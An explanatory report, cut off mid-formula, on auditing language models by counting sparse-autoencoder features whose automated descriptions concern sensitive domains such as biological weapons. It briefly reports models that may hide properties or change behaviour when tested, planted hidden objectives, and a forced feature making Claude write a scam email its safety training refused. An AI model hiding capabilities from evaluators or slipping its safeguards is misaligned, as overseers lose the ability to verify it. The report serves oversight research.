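# Counting labelled features to audit what a model has learned

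## What is counted, and what the count is meant to show

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts using example data. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training produces no written record of what the network has learned. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Since 2023, researchers have been able to attach a short written description, such as "legal clauses" or "scam emails", to each of the thousands or millions of parts they can pick out inside a language model. An auditor with a list of these descriptions can count the ones that concern biological weapons, or any other worrying subject, and treat the number as evidence of what the model has learned. The quality of that evidence depends on what the parts are and where the descriptions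 come from.

### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers, called activations. A mid-sized open model has about four thousand of them per token at each layer. A neuron is one unit of the network and outputs one number at each position in the input. In language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and researchers say it fires when its output is above zero.

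Reading a model's neurons one at a time works when each neuron responds to a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron whose output is large whenever the token is the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. Turning that neuron up or down by hand pushes the model's text towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are less specific, and one may respond strongly to several subjects with no visible connection, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction (a particular combination of many neurons' outputs), and the directions overlap a little. This makes neurons hard to count by subject, because it is unclear whether a neuron that responds to anthrax,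 cricket scores and French verbs, for example, belongs on a list of weapons neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second, much simpler model, which researchers train to rewrite the first model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many. Each feature is one learned direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's mid-sized production model, and the formulas here follow theirs. Let $x$ be the list of $D$ activations for one token. The encoder turns it into a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

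$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training sets all the $W$ and $b$ values. It does so by minimising the sum of two quantities, averaged over a great many tokens. The reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones:

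$$L_{rec} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The sparsity penalty charges for every feature in use, at a price $\lambda$ that the researchers choose:

$$L_{sparse} = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_i \rVert$$

Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $K$ strongest features for each input.

Neither quantity measures meaning. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why there is reason to hope for readable features. A large body of text covers a vast number of concepts, but any single passage contains only a few, so a code that uses few features at a time has some chance of matching the concepts. Features often do match concepts, but this is an empirical finding, and training does not guarantee it for any particular feature.

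An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned, and the dictionary's width is the number of features. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. Activations rebuilt from the features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the features may miss up to 35% of it. Most features did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. When the researchers examined 50 random neurons and 50 random features, the neurons were harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

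An auditor can count either kind of unit. This report uses "component" for both, meaning a part of a network that a person can read and describe on its own.

### Descriptions, and the proposal to count them

Nobody can label 34 million features by hand, so researchers use a language model to do the labelling. They run the model under study on a large collection of text and record the passages on which a component is most active. They then ask a second language model what those passages have in common. The answer is the component's description, and the model or procedure that writes it is called the labeller. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) trace the approach to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. Others soon applied it to SAE features.

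Descriptions vary widely. Peng and colleagues list "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia" next to "Something that ends in 'it'". One feature in the largest Claude dictionary has the description "Developing biological weapons". It activates most strongly on passages about anthrax, how hard biological agents are to detect, and how an attack could pass for a natural pandemic. A description summarizes where a component is active, and it can be too broad or wrong.

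Under the proposal, an auditor describes every component and then picks a sensitive domain, meaning a subject where knowledge could do harm or breach privacy. A sorter (a keyword rule or another language model) identifies the descriptions that belong to the domain. The domain count is the number of these descriptions, and the domain share is that number divided by the total number of described components. If the sorter put 41 features of a 16,384-feature dictionary under biological weapons, the domain count would be 41 and the domain share 0.25%. The auditor then treats the figure as a fact about the whole model.

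That last step is unusual, because most work with features starts from a prompt and looks at which features respond to it. Templeton and colleagues found features of interest mainly with targeted prompts, because their dictionaries held too many features to inspect. Some researchers have looked at a whole dictionary, however. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an explainer from Google, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 labelled features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They noticed that many of the features concerned programming, and judged that this likely reflected the training data. This is plausible, and an audit would rely on the same kind of inference, but they made it only in passing and did not test it.

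### Presence, amount and change

A domain count can support claims of very different strength, and much of the confusion about such counts comes from mistaking one claim for another. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating the method in full, for image models, in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They place every neuron of a network in a searchable space of meanings and list the questions a user could then ask: whether the model has learned a given concept, which concepts two models share and which are unique to one of them, and how the concepts change when the training changes. These questions correspond closely to three claims, about presence, amount and change.

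Presence is the claim that the model represents the domain at all. A single well-checked feature is enough to establish it, so for this purpose the size of the count hardly matters. A count of zero, however, is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of the domain. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford in an image classifier, and took this as a gap in the model's knowledge that more training data might fill. But a language model can have knowledge that doesn't appear as a labelled feature. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet their 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. This may be partly because features combine. A feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, even if it had no feature of its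 own.

Amount is the claim that one model represents more of the domain than another. A higher count does not necessarily support this claim. If one model has sixty weapons features and another has twenty, the first may represent more about weapons, or it may divide the same knowledge among narrower features. The researchers may also have given it a larger dictionary, since one broad feature in a small dictionary tends to become several narrow ones in a large one. Two SAEs trained separately on two models also have no common list of features to compare. Wu and Che (2026) start from this problem in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features jointly on several open models, describe it once, and then measure how strongly each new model uses each existing feature. This gives a strength for every feature, which is more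 informative than a count.

A claim about change is that training added or removed some of the model's knowledge of the domain. For example, a developer might want to know whether filtering the training data kept virology out, or whether later training put it back. In one respect, change is easier to measure than amount. If the labeller and the sorter make the same mistakes before and after training, some of those mistakes should cancel, so the count could still move in the right direction even if its absolute value is wrong. This depends on keeping the dictionary and the text fixed while the model changes, which is hard to do.

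There is some evidence that features can reveal what training has added to a model. Wu and Che planted hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two models and fitted a second dictionary to whatever the shared one failed to reconstruct. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six runs. These conditions were favourable, because the objectives were narrow and the researchers knew what they had planted. The result also concerned the rank of one feature, so it does not show whether such features add up to a meaningful total for a subject as broad as biology.

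### Why auditors want an inventory

The usual way to find out what a model knows is a behavioural evaluation, which judges the model by its outputs. Such tests need few resources and are enough for many purposes. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that they can show that a capability is present. But after reviewing 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, they argue that such rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and that its capacity for catastrophe is bounded. Behavioural tests cannot show that a property is absent, because a model that hides it during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that these tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

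Someone has to think of the questions, and the model may refuse to answer them or may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Refusal is easy to study in language models that censor politically sensitive Chinese topics, because they are known to refuse and the facts are public. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes an attempt to get around these refusals with an SAE. On a question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests, one of the active features concerned handing out leaflets, which an auditor could take as a hint of what the model knows. The hint is weak, partly because the researchers had removed text with sensitive keywords from the material used to produce the feature descriptions, so that the descriptions could not give away the answers.

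An inventory may also reveal things that nobody asked about. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are mainly useful for this kind of discovery. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control, simpler methods tend to work better. In one comparison across 113 text-classification tasks, a classifier built on SAE features did no better than one built directly on the activations. A domain count falls between looking for a known concept and discovering unknown ones, because the auditor names the domain in advance but not its contents. The auditor might find something unexpected in the list of features, but not from the total alone.

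*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda for the field, rates evaluations that look inside a model as likely feasible already. Seth and Sankarapu are more guarded. They think interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself, and they want audits to add internal evidence from linear probes (small classifiers trained to detect one chosen property), experiments that swap activations, and comparisons before and after training. Their list does not include counts of labelled features. Auditors most need help showing that something is absent from a model, since behavioural tests already handle presence well, but absence is the claim that a count of zero supports least.

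### Representing a subject and acting on it

Even a perfect count would show only which subjects a model represents, and a model can represent a subject without being able to do much with it. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They found features for biological weapons, scams, backdoors in code and treacherous turns, and wrote that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Any model trained on a wide range of text will have been exposed to all of these subjects. The passages that activate the weapons feature, for example, read like general discussion of the threat that a newspaper might print.

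However, at least some features in sensitive domains affect what the model does. When the researchers forced the scam-email feature to a high value, Claude wrote a scam email that its safety training would normally have led it to refuse. This counts against dismissing such features as mere traces of text the model has read. But the experiment only shows what happens when someone forces a single feature on, and writing a scam email takes no rare skill.

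A feature can also serve the opposite purpose from the one its description suggests. When Claude 3 Sonnet was asked how to make methamphetamine, it began to refuse, and the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harmful content such as drugs, violence and credit-card theft. A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, so safety training could in principle add features in a sensitive domain, and a model that reliably refuses such requests might have a higher count in that domain than one that helps.

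For reasons like these, Dreyer and colleagues hold that it is not enough to find a concept in a network without also finding out how the network uses it. Wu and Che apply the same caution in their audits. They accept a feature that is active on a prompt as evidence about a model only if the model makes strong use of it, the feature corresponds to a difference in behaviour, or the behaviour changes when they intervene on the feature. A domain count includes every component whose description fits, without any such check.

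## Writing and scoring the descriptions

A domain count uses every description as written, so mistakes in the descriptions cause mistakes in the total. The error rate depends on an almost entirely automatic procedure in which one language model writes the descriptions and another usually grades them.

### From activations to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, for SAEs of two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. In a Gemma dictionary of about 131,000 features, an average of 15% per layer never fired, and 30% fired 200 times or fewer. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training text, only 1% never fired. A feature that never fires can't get a description, so the choice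 of corpus affects the number of described components, which is the denominator of the domain share.

For each feature that fired often enough, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens and marked the tokens on which the feature was active, along with the strength of each activation. The labeller, Llama 3.1 70B, read the passages and wrote a short description of what they had in common. They instructed it not to list several possible interpretations and allowed it to ignore uninformative examples. These instructions keep descriptions short, but they also bias the labeller towards a single concept when the passages contain two.

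Descriptions are cheap to write but cost more to check thoroughly. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues put the price of writing a million descriptions at $200, but by their figures, testing all of them on 100 passages each would cost nearly $6,000, even with an inexpensive model. An auditor can easily afford to describe a whole dictionary, and may be tempted to leave most of the descriptions unchecked.

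### Testing a description against text

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring, which became the standard test. A language model receives only the description and a passage, and predicts how active the component will be at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the description was no help. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since they concern the neurons of an old model and a labeller from 2023.

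Simulation scoring penalises overly broad descriptions too little. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description is "the word stop", the simulator will mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may reflect the simulator's ability to spot patterns more than the quality of the description.

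Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. In detection, a language model sees the description and both kinds of passage, and predicts which ones activate the feature. Fuzzing tests the description on individual words. The model sees passages with certain tokens marked, sometimes the wrong ones, and judges whether the marks are correct. The two tests can disagree. A description of one feature as linking verbs in formal or descriptive writing scored 0.9 on fuzzing and only 0.43 on detection, because it named the right kind of word but was too vague to pick out the right passages. Detection is more relevant to a domain count, because the count is about subjects.

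Both tests have a weakness that matters greatly in sensitive domains. The non-activating passages are usually a random sample of the corpus, so they are nearly always on unrelated subjects. For a feature that responds to anthrax, the model would have to tell anthrax passages from recipes and football reports. The description "infectious disease" would pass about as well as "biological weapons", yet the auditor needs to know which is right. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the counterexamples from passages that activate similar features, which would make the test much harder.

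### Testing a description by intervening

All of these tests ask when a component is active. Another kind of test changes the component and looks at the model's output. Paulo and colleagues have the model continue a prompt $x$ twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up. A second language model $\mathcal{M}$ then estimates how likely the description $z$ is, given each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,[\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(z \mid g)]\Big]$$

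Here $g$ is the normal text and $i$ is the text with the intervention. The score is positive if the intervention makes the description easier to guess. Researchers should compare features at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat a few words whatever the feature is, and those words are easy to describe.

Some features make sense only through their effect on the output. Turning up one Gemma feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores showed a slight tendency toward higher intervention scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features with a clear link to the input are typical of early layers, while features with a clear effect on the output emerge later. An auditor who describes a late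 layer only from its activating passages may therefore miss what many of its features do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes writing descriptions from a feature's effect on the output instead, though this works only for features whose effect the model's vocabulary can express.

Descriptions written from activating text have done badly on causal tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect. Features may do better than neurons, but some may have no subject to describe. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose weights point to a coherent group of words. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma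 models qualified. That fraction depends on their thresholds, but the group is real, since switching off one of its features nearly always changed the model's prediction of the associated word more than switching off a comparable feature from outside the group. Some of the other features may do internal work, such as directing the model's attention, but a labeller will usually write a description for them anyway.

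### How good the descriptions are

*DECODE* (2026) points out that SAE features come with no true description to compare against, so every estimate of quality depends on tests such as detection and fuzzing. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the median description scored about 0.75 on both tests, compared with 0.51 for a random description. A quarter of descriptions scored below about 0.63 on detection. A better labeller would not have helped much, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human wrote descriptions about as good as those of Llama 3.1 70B.

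These medians are more trustworthy than the score of any single feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

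A value of 0.75 or more counts as good and a value below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Labeller | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

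Detection holds up best, but a new random draw of passages from the same corpus changes how the features rank on every test. Average scores barely moved, with mean detection on Pythia staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. The unstable rankings undermine the obvious remedy of counting only the descriptions that score well. On simulation and detection, the ten or twenty best features from one draw overlapped with the best from another no more than expected by chance, so a strict quality filter would probably admit a different set each time. The study was small, with at most 267 features per condition and one layer per model, and it measured the scores but not the resulting counts.

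A description can be accurate and still give a false idea of what a feature covers. If a feature fires on some requests for dangerous information but not on others just like them, "harmful requests" will still fit every passage the labeller sees. To test for this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. The method uses no description, so a bad one can't distort the result. Human judges confirmed that the new passages were a fair test. They rated 79% of those that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

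Most features fired on most of the new passages, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes one possible cause of low sensitivity. In SAEs that keep only the $K$ strongest features, rephrasing a passage can push a feature just below the cutoff. Low sensitivity is not always a fault, because a rare feature may represent a specific wording.

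The sensitivity results may be too favourable for an auditor's purposes. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, along with features that stopped firing when they shortened the passage. Of 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature dictionary, 2,061 remained. The excluded features probably include those for subjects as rare as biological weapons.

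### One feature with two descriptions

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and their descriptions, has two different descriptions of feature 90801, which belongs to a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini, using a method from OpenAI, described it as "keywords related to bio-weapons and biological research". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using EleutherAI's method with the 20 strongest activations, described it as technical terminology in formal documents such as research papers and patents. A sorter looking for biological weapons would include the feature under the first description but not the second, so the count could change even though the model had not.

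The entry shows no activating passages, so a reader can't check directly which description is right, but the other information suggests it is the broader one. The feature is active on 0.462% of tokens, or about one in 216, and text about biological weapons must be far rarer than that in a general web corpus. The words the feature promotes most, including "friendly" and "ably", are also unrelated to weapons, though its effect on them is very small. If the broader description is right, a count based on GPT-4o-mini's descriptions includes at least one feature wrongly labelled as being about weapons.

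### How errors add up in a total

Someone studying a single feature can fix a poor description by reading more passages, trying an intervention and rewriting it. An auditor who counts thousands of descriptions has to rely on the errors cancelling out, and for a rare subject they generally won't. Suppose that 40 features in a dictionary of 16,384 really concern biological weapons. The labeller misses 10 of them and wrongly gives a weapons description to 0.2% of the rest, which is about 33 features. The count is then 63, and more than half of the features in it are wrong, even though the labeller classified 99.7% of the dictionary correctly. An auditor can correct the total for these errors only if someone has measured the error rates.

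Labelling errors also tend to run in particular directions, and a common complaint is that descriptions are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a rival labeller, gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. The feature actually responds to the programming language Dart, and text written to fit the description did not activate it. Another feature was described as "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show the new labeller's advantages, but EleutherAI had already found that a significant fraction of 300 descriptions had the same fault. If a labeller writes "microbiology" for features that respond to the production of anthrax, those features are left out of the weapons count, and the domain looks smaller than it is.

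Descriptions based only on the strongest activations can have the opposite effect. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top passages were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The feature also activated more weakly on "buff" and the television character Buffy. The description from the top passages scored 0.74 on detection, and one from the whole range of activations scored 0.93. Similarly, a general feature for disease outbreaks might fire most strongly on reports of anthrax attacks and so receive a weapons description. Sampling the whole range is better on average, but it sometimes produces a worse description. For one feature, the labeller used the top passages to write a good description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Given the whole range, it produced a vague remark about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

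Some components have several meanings but only one description. If a neuron responds to botulinum toxin both as a weapon and as a cosmetic treatment, it is counted under weapons only if the labeller chose that meaning. Feldhus and Kopf point to PRISM, a method that writes several descriptions for each component. This would keep both meanings, but the auditor would then have to decide whether to count components or meanings. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) uses the term "collision" for the reverse problem, in which many features share one description. The description may be accurate for each feature, but the auditor can't tell from it how the features differ, or whether they differ in any way that matters.

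When one labeller describes a whole dictionary, its habits affect every description. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) studied language models that grade text and picked out 140 features that distinguish good summaries from bad ones. One small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had written all the descriptions. Of these, 36 were about numbers and 21 about code, and only a few related directly to judging a summary. The descriptions alone don't show whether the features really respond to numbers and code or the labeller missed what they do.

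Even a perfect labeller can write a misleading description if the example sentences all come from one corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. With novels, the top sentences were about people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Across four corpora, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

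More worryingly, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, against 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to each corpus covering only a small region of the model's space of possible sentences. Similar sentences are also close together in that space, so the top sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another.

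SAE features are less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions of features from a randomly initialised SAE scored about 0.55, far below those from a trained one, and changing the corpus hardly affected the median score. But a stable median doesn't guarantee that the same features get weapons descriptions. A corpus with a lot of security news will supply weapons passages for features that also respond to other things, so the count of weapons features may rise with no change in the model. The usual advice is to repeat the labelling on several corpora.

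In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead match features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They then amplify each feature to see whether the tagged subject appears in the model's writing. A description that passes this test doesn't depend on which passages are in a particular corpus. However, they kept only the 50 best feature-tag matches in each run, whereas an inventory needs a description for every feature.

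## From descriptions to a domain count

Sensible ways of deciding which features belong to a domain can give very different totals. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, looked for safety-related features in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B, so that they could choose training examples that covered as many of them as possible. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the 129,130 available descriptions and marked 11,470 (about 9%) as safety-related. The researchers preferred a rule that ignored the descriptions and counted any feature that was active on a larger fraction of safety prompts than of general ones. This rule gave 54,390 features (41% of the dictionary) with one set of safety prompts, and 30,861 (24%) with another set made up of harmless requests that look dangerous.

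These totals were by-products, and the rule was deliberately generous because Li and colleagues considered missing a risk worse than including a redundant feature. But the model and the dictionary were the same throughout, so the differences between the three totals came from the choice of sorter. An auditor who published any one of them as a fact about Llama would mostly be reporting the effect of that choice.

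### Sorting the descriptions

A keyword list takes little effort to apply, and anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. It fails when the labeller and the auditor use different words. Among the features that Li and colleagues list, the keyword "weapon" would find "references to biological weapons and related events" but not "terms related to explosions or detonations". Keywords also match unintended senses of a word. In an audit of attacks on language models, "jailbreak" would match a feature for jailbreaking smartphones. Adding keywords reduces misses but produces more false matches. For example, "pathogen" would recover some weapons features, along with many about vaccines and food poisoning.

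A language-model judge reads the whole description, so it can recognise that detonations are related to weapons. But its results depend on how the domain is defined. Li and colleagues asked the judge whether each feature was "safety-related" without defining the term. When they labelled 50 features by hand, they counted copyright law and electoral processes as safety, which another auditor might not.

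LLM judges can agree well with people. In *SAFER* (2025), Shi, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o and human annotators read the passages that activated 500 random features and rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. However, the researchers had tuned that dictionary on safety data. If a domain makes up 0.2% of a dictionary, a random sample of 500 features would contain about one member, so even near-perfect agreement would provide almost no information about how many members the judge misses. People also disagree with each other. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts who sorted features into categories agreed on 84.2% of them, even though both had seen the same suggestions from GPT-4o.

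The remaining option is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the sorter accepts every description whose similarity to the name of the domain exceeds a threshold. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

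Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built a tool that does this for about 65,000 features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. It accepts descriptions with a similarity above 0.5 and shows the number of features in each category, such as food or mammals. Searching for "fox" consistently brought up features about Fox News. Users can change the default threshold of 0.5, which changes the counts. Dreyer and colleagues use a less arbitrary cutoff for image models. They also measure the similarity to an empty text, and give a neuron a label only if the label is a closer match than the empty text. *ConceptViz* (2025) avoids a threshold by taking the 10, 100 or 1,000 closest features across many dictionaries. This is a good way to find the dictionary with the most material on a subject, but it can't show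 how many features there are on that subject, because the user chooses the number in advance.

None of these sorters can detect when a feature's description is wrong or superficial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined a feature that looked like a reasoning feature because it was active on worked algebra and step-by-step planning. The feature responded just as strongly to a sentence about test samples sorted by category on a laboratory rack, because it tracked technical vocabulary rather than reasoning. In the same way, a bioweapons count could wrongly include a feature that only tracks laboratory vocabulary.

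Li and colleagues' preferred rule skips the descriptions and starts from labelled examples. It accepted 86% of the judge's features that were ever active on the first set of safety prompts, but these made up only 14% of everything it accepted. Even among its 50 highest-scoring features, the researchers judged ten to be generic, including one about pedicures. Baker (2026) uses a stricter method in *ESSI*. Working with an image generator, Baker ranks features by how much more active they are on a concept than on others, then searches for the smallest set that lets a simple classifier detect the concept almost as well as it could with every feature. The size of that set measures how few features are enough to detect the concept, so ten features that all respond to anthrax might count as one.

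The most defensible way to count the features in a domain is probably to collect candidates with a broad keyword or embedding search, then have a judge use a written definition to decide which ones belong. This procedure can still miss features, and the auditor needs to measure how many.

### What to add up

Suppose that a dictionary has $N$ described components, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the sorter accepts component $i$ and 0 otherwise. In symbols, the domain count and share are

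$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = \frac{C}{N}$$

The denominator needs care because public dictionaries have gaps. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up four important features of a recent Gemma dictionary on Neuronpedia. One had no description, and three had no record of the text that activated them, so nobody could check the descriptions that did exist. If rare features are more likely to lack a description, the share will be too low for rare subjects.

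A count treats ten near-copies of one feature as ten pieces of knowledge. When Templeton and colleagues looked at the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. There may be three concepts here or five. To count distinct concepts, an auditor can embed the descriptions, link every pair with a similarity of at least $\tau$, and count the connected groups:

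$$K_\tau = \text{number of groups among accepted components after linking pairs with } \mathrm{sim} \ge \tau$$

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) groups 36,864 descriptions from a small model by similarity, though for browsing and not for counting. Dreyer and colleagues measure duplication without a threshold, by averaging each component's similarity to its nearest neighbour among the $m$ components in question:

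$$I_{red} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq k} \, \mathrm{sim}(k, j)$$

Merging can also introduce errors. If anthrax is linked to bacteria and bacteria to antibiotics, a chain of such links can merge the whole of medicine into one concept. Overly broad descriptions, such as those *SAEExplainer* criticises, make unlike features look alike. Features with similar meanings can also have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which a model must distinguish to recognise both animals. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026), features whose descriptions were near-paraphrases differed widely on a measure of abstractness.

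The other two statistics weight each component. If $r_i$ is the firing rate of component $i$, then

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, r_i$$

is the average number of accepted components that are active on a token. It depends on the text, and a single mistake can dominate it. The Llama feature with two descriptions on Neuronpedia fires on 0.462% of tokens. Forty genuine weapons features that each fire on 0.001% would add up to 0.04%, less than a tenth as much as this one doubtful feature.

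Alternatively, let $e_i$ be the effect of component $i$ on the model's outputs, for example the average drop in the probability of correct answers to a fixed set of questions when the auditor switches the component off:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, e_i$$

In image classifiers, Dreyer and colleagues score each neuron by both its meaning and its contribution to a prediction. The contribution score is the only statistic here that distinguishes subjects the model uses from subjects it only represents. It requires a separate experiment for every accepted component, and effects measured one at a time may not sum to their combined effect. If two components do the same job, switching off either one may change nothing, in which case both score zero.

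| Statistic | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count $C$ | Presence, after a person has confirmed at least one member; change, if the dictionary stays fixed | Depends on dictionary width |
| Share $S$ | Rough comparisons of amount between dictionaries of similar width | Moves when unrelated features gain or lose descriptions |
| Distinct concepts $K_\tau$ | Amount, in the sense of breadth | Depends on the merging threshold |
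| Weighted by firing rate $A$ | Change in how often the domain is active on a fixed text | A few broad features can dominate |
| Weighted by effect $E$ | Amount and change, in the sense of use | Expensive, and specific to the chosen questions |

### Correcting for the sorter's mistakes

All five statistics inherit the sorter's errors, and for a rare domain these can be larger than the thing the auditor wants to measure. Let $p$ be the true share of the domain. The sorter's recall $R$ is the fraction of true members that it accepts, and its false-positive rate $F$ is the fraction of non-members that it accepts. Accepted components come from both groups, so the observed share $q$ is

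$$q = Rp + F(1 - p)$$

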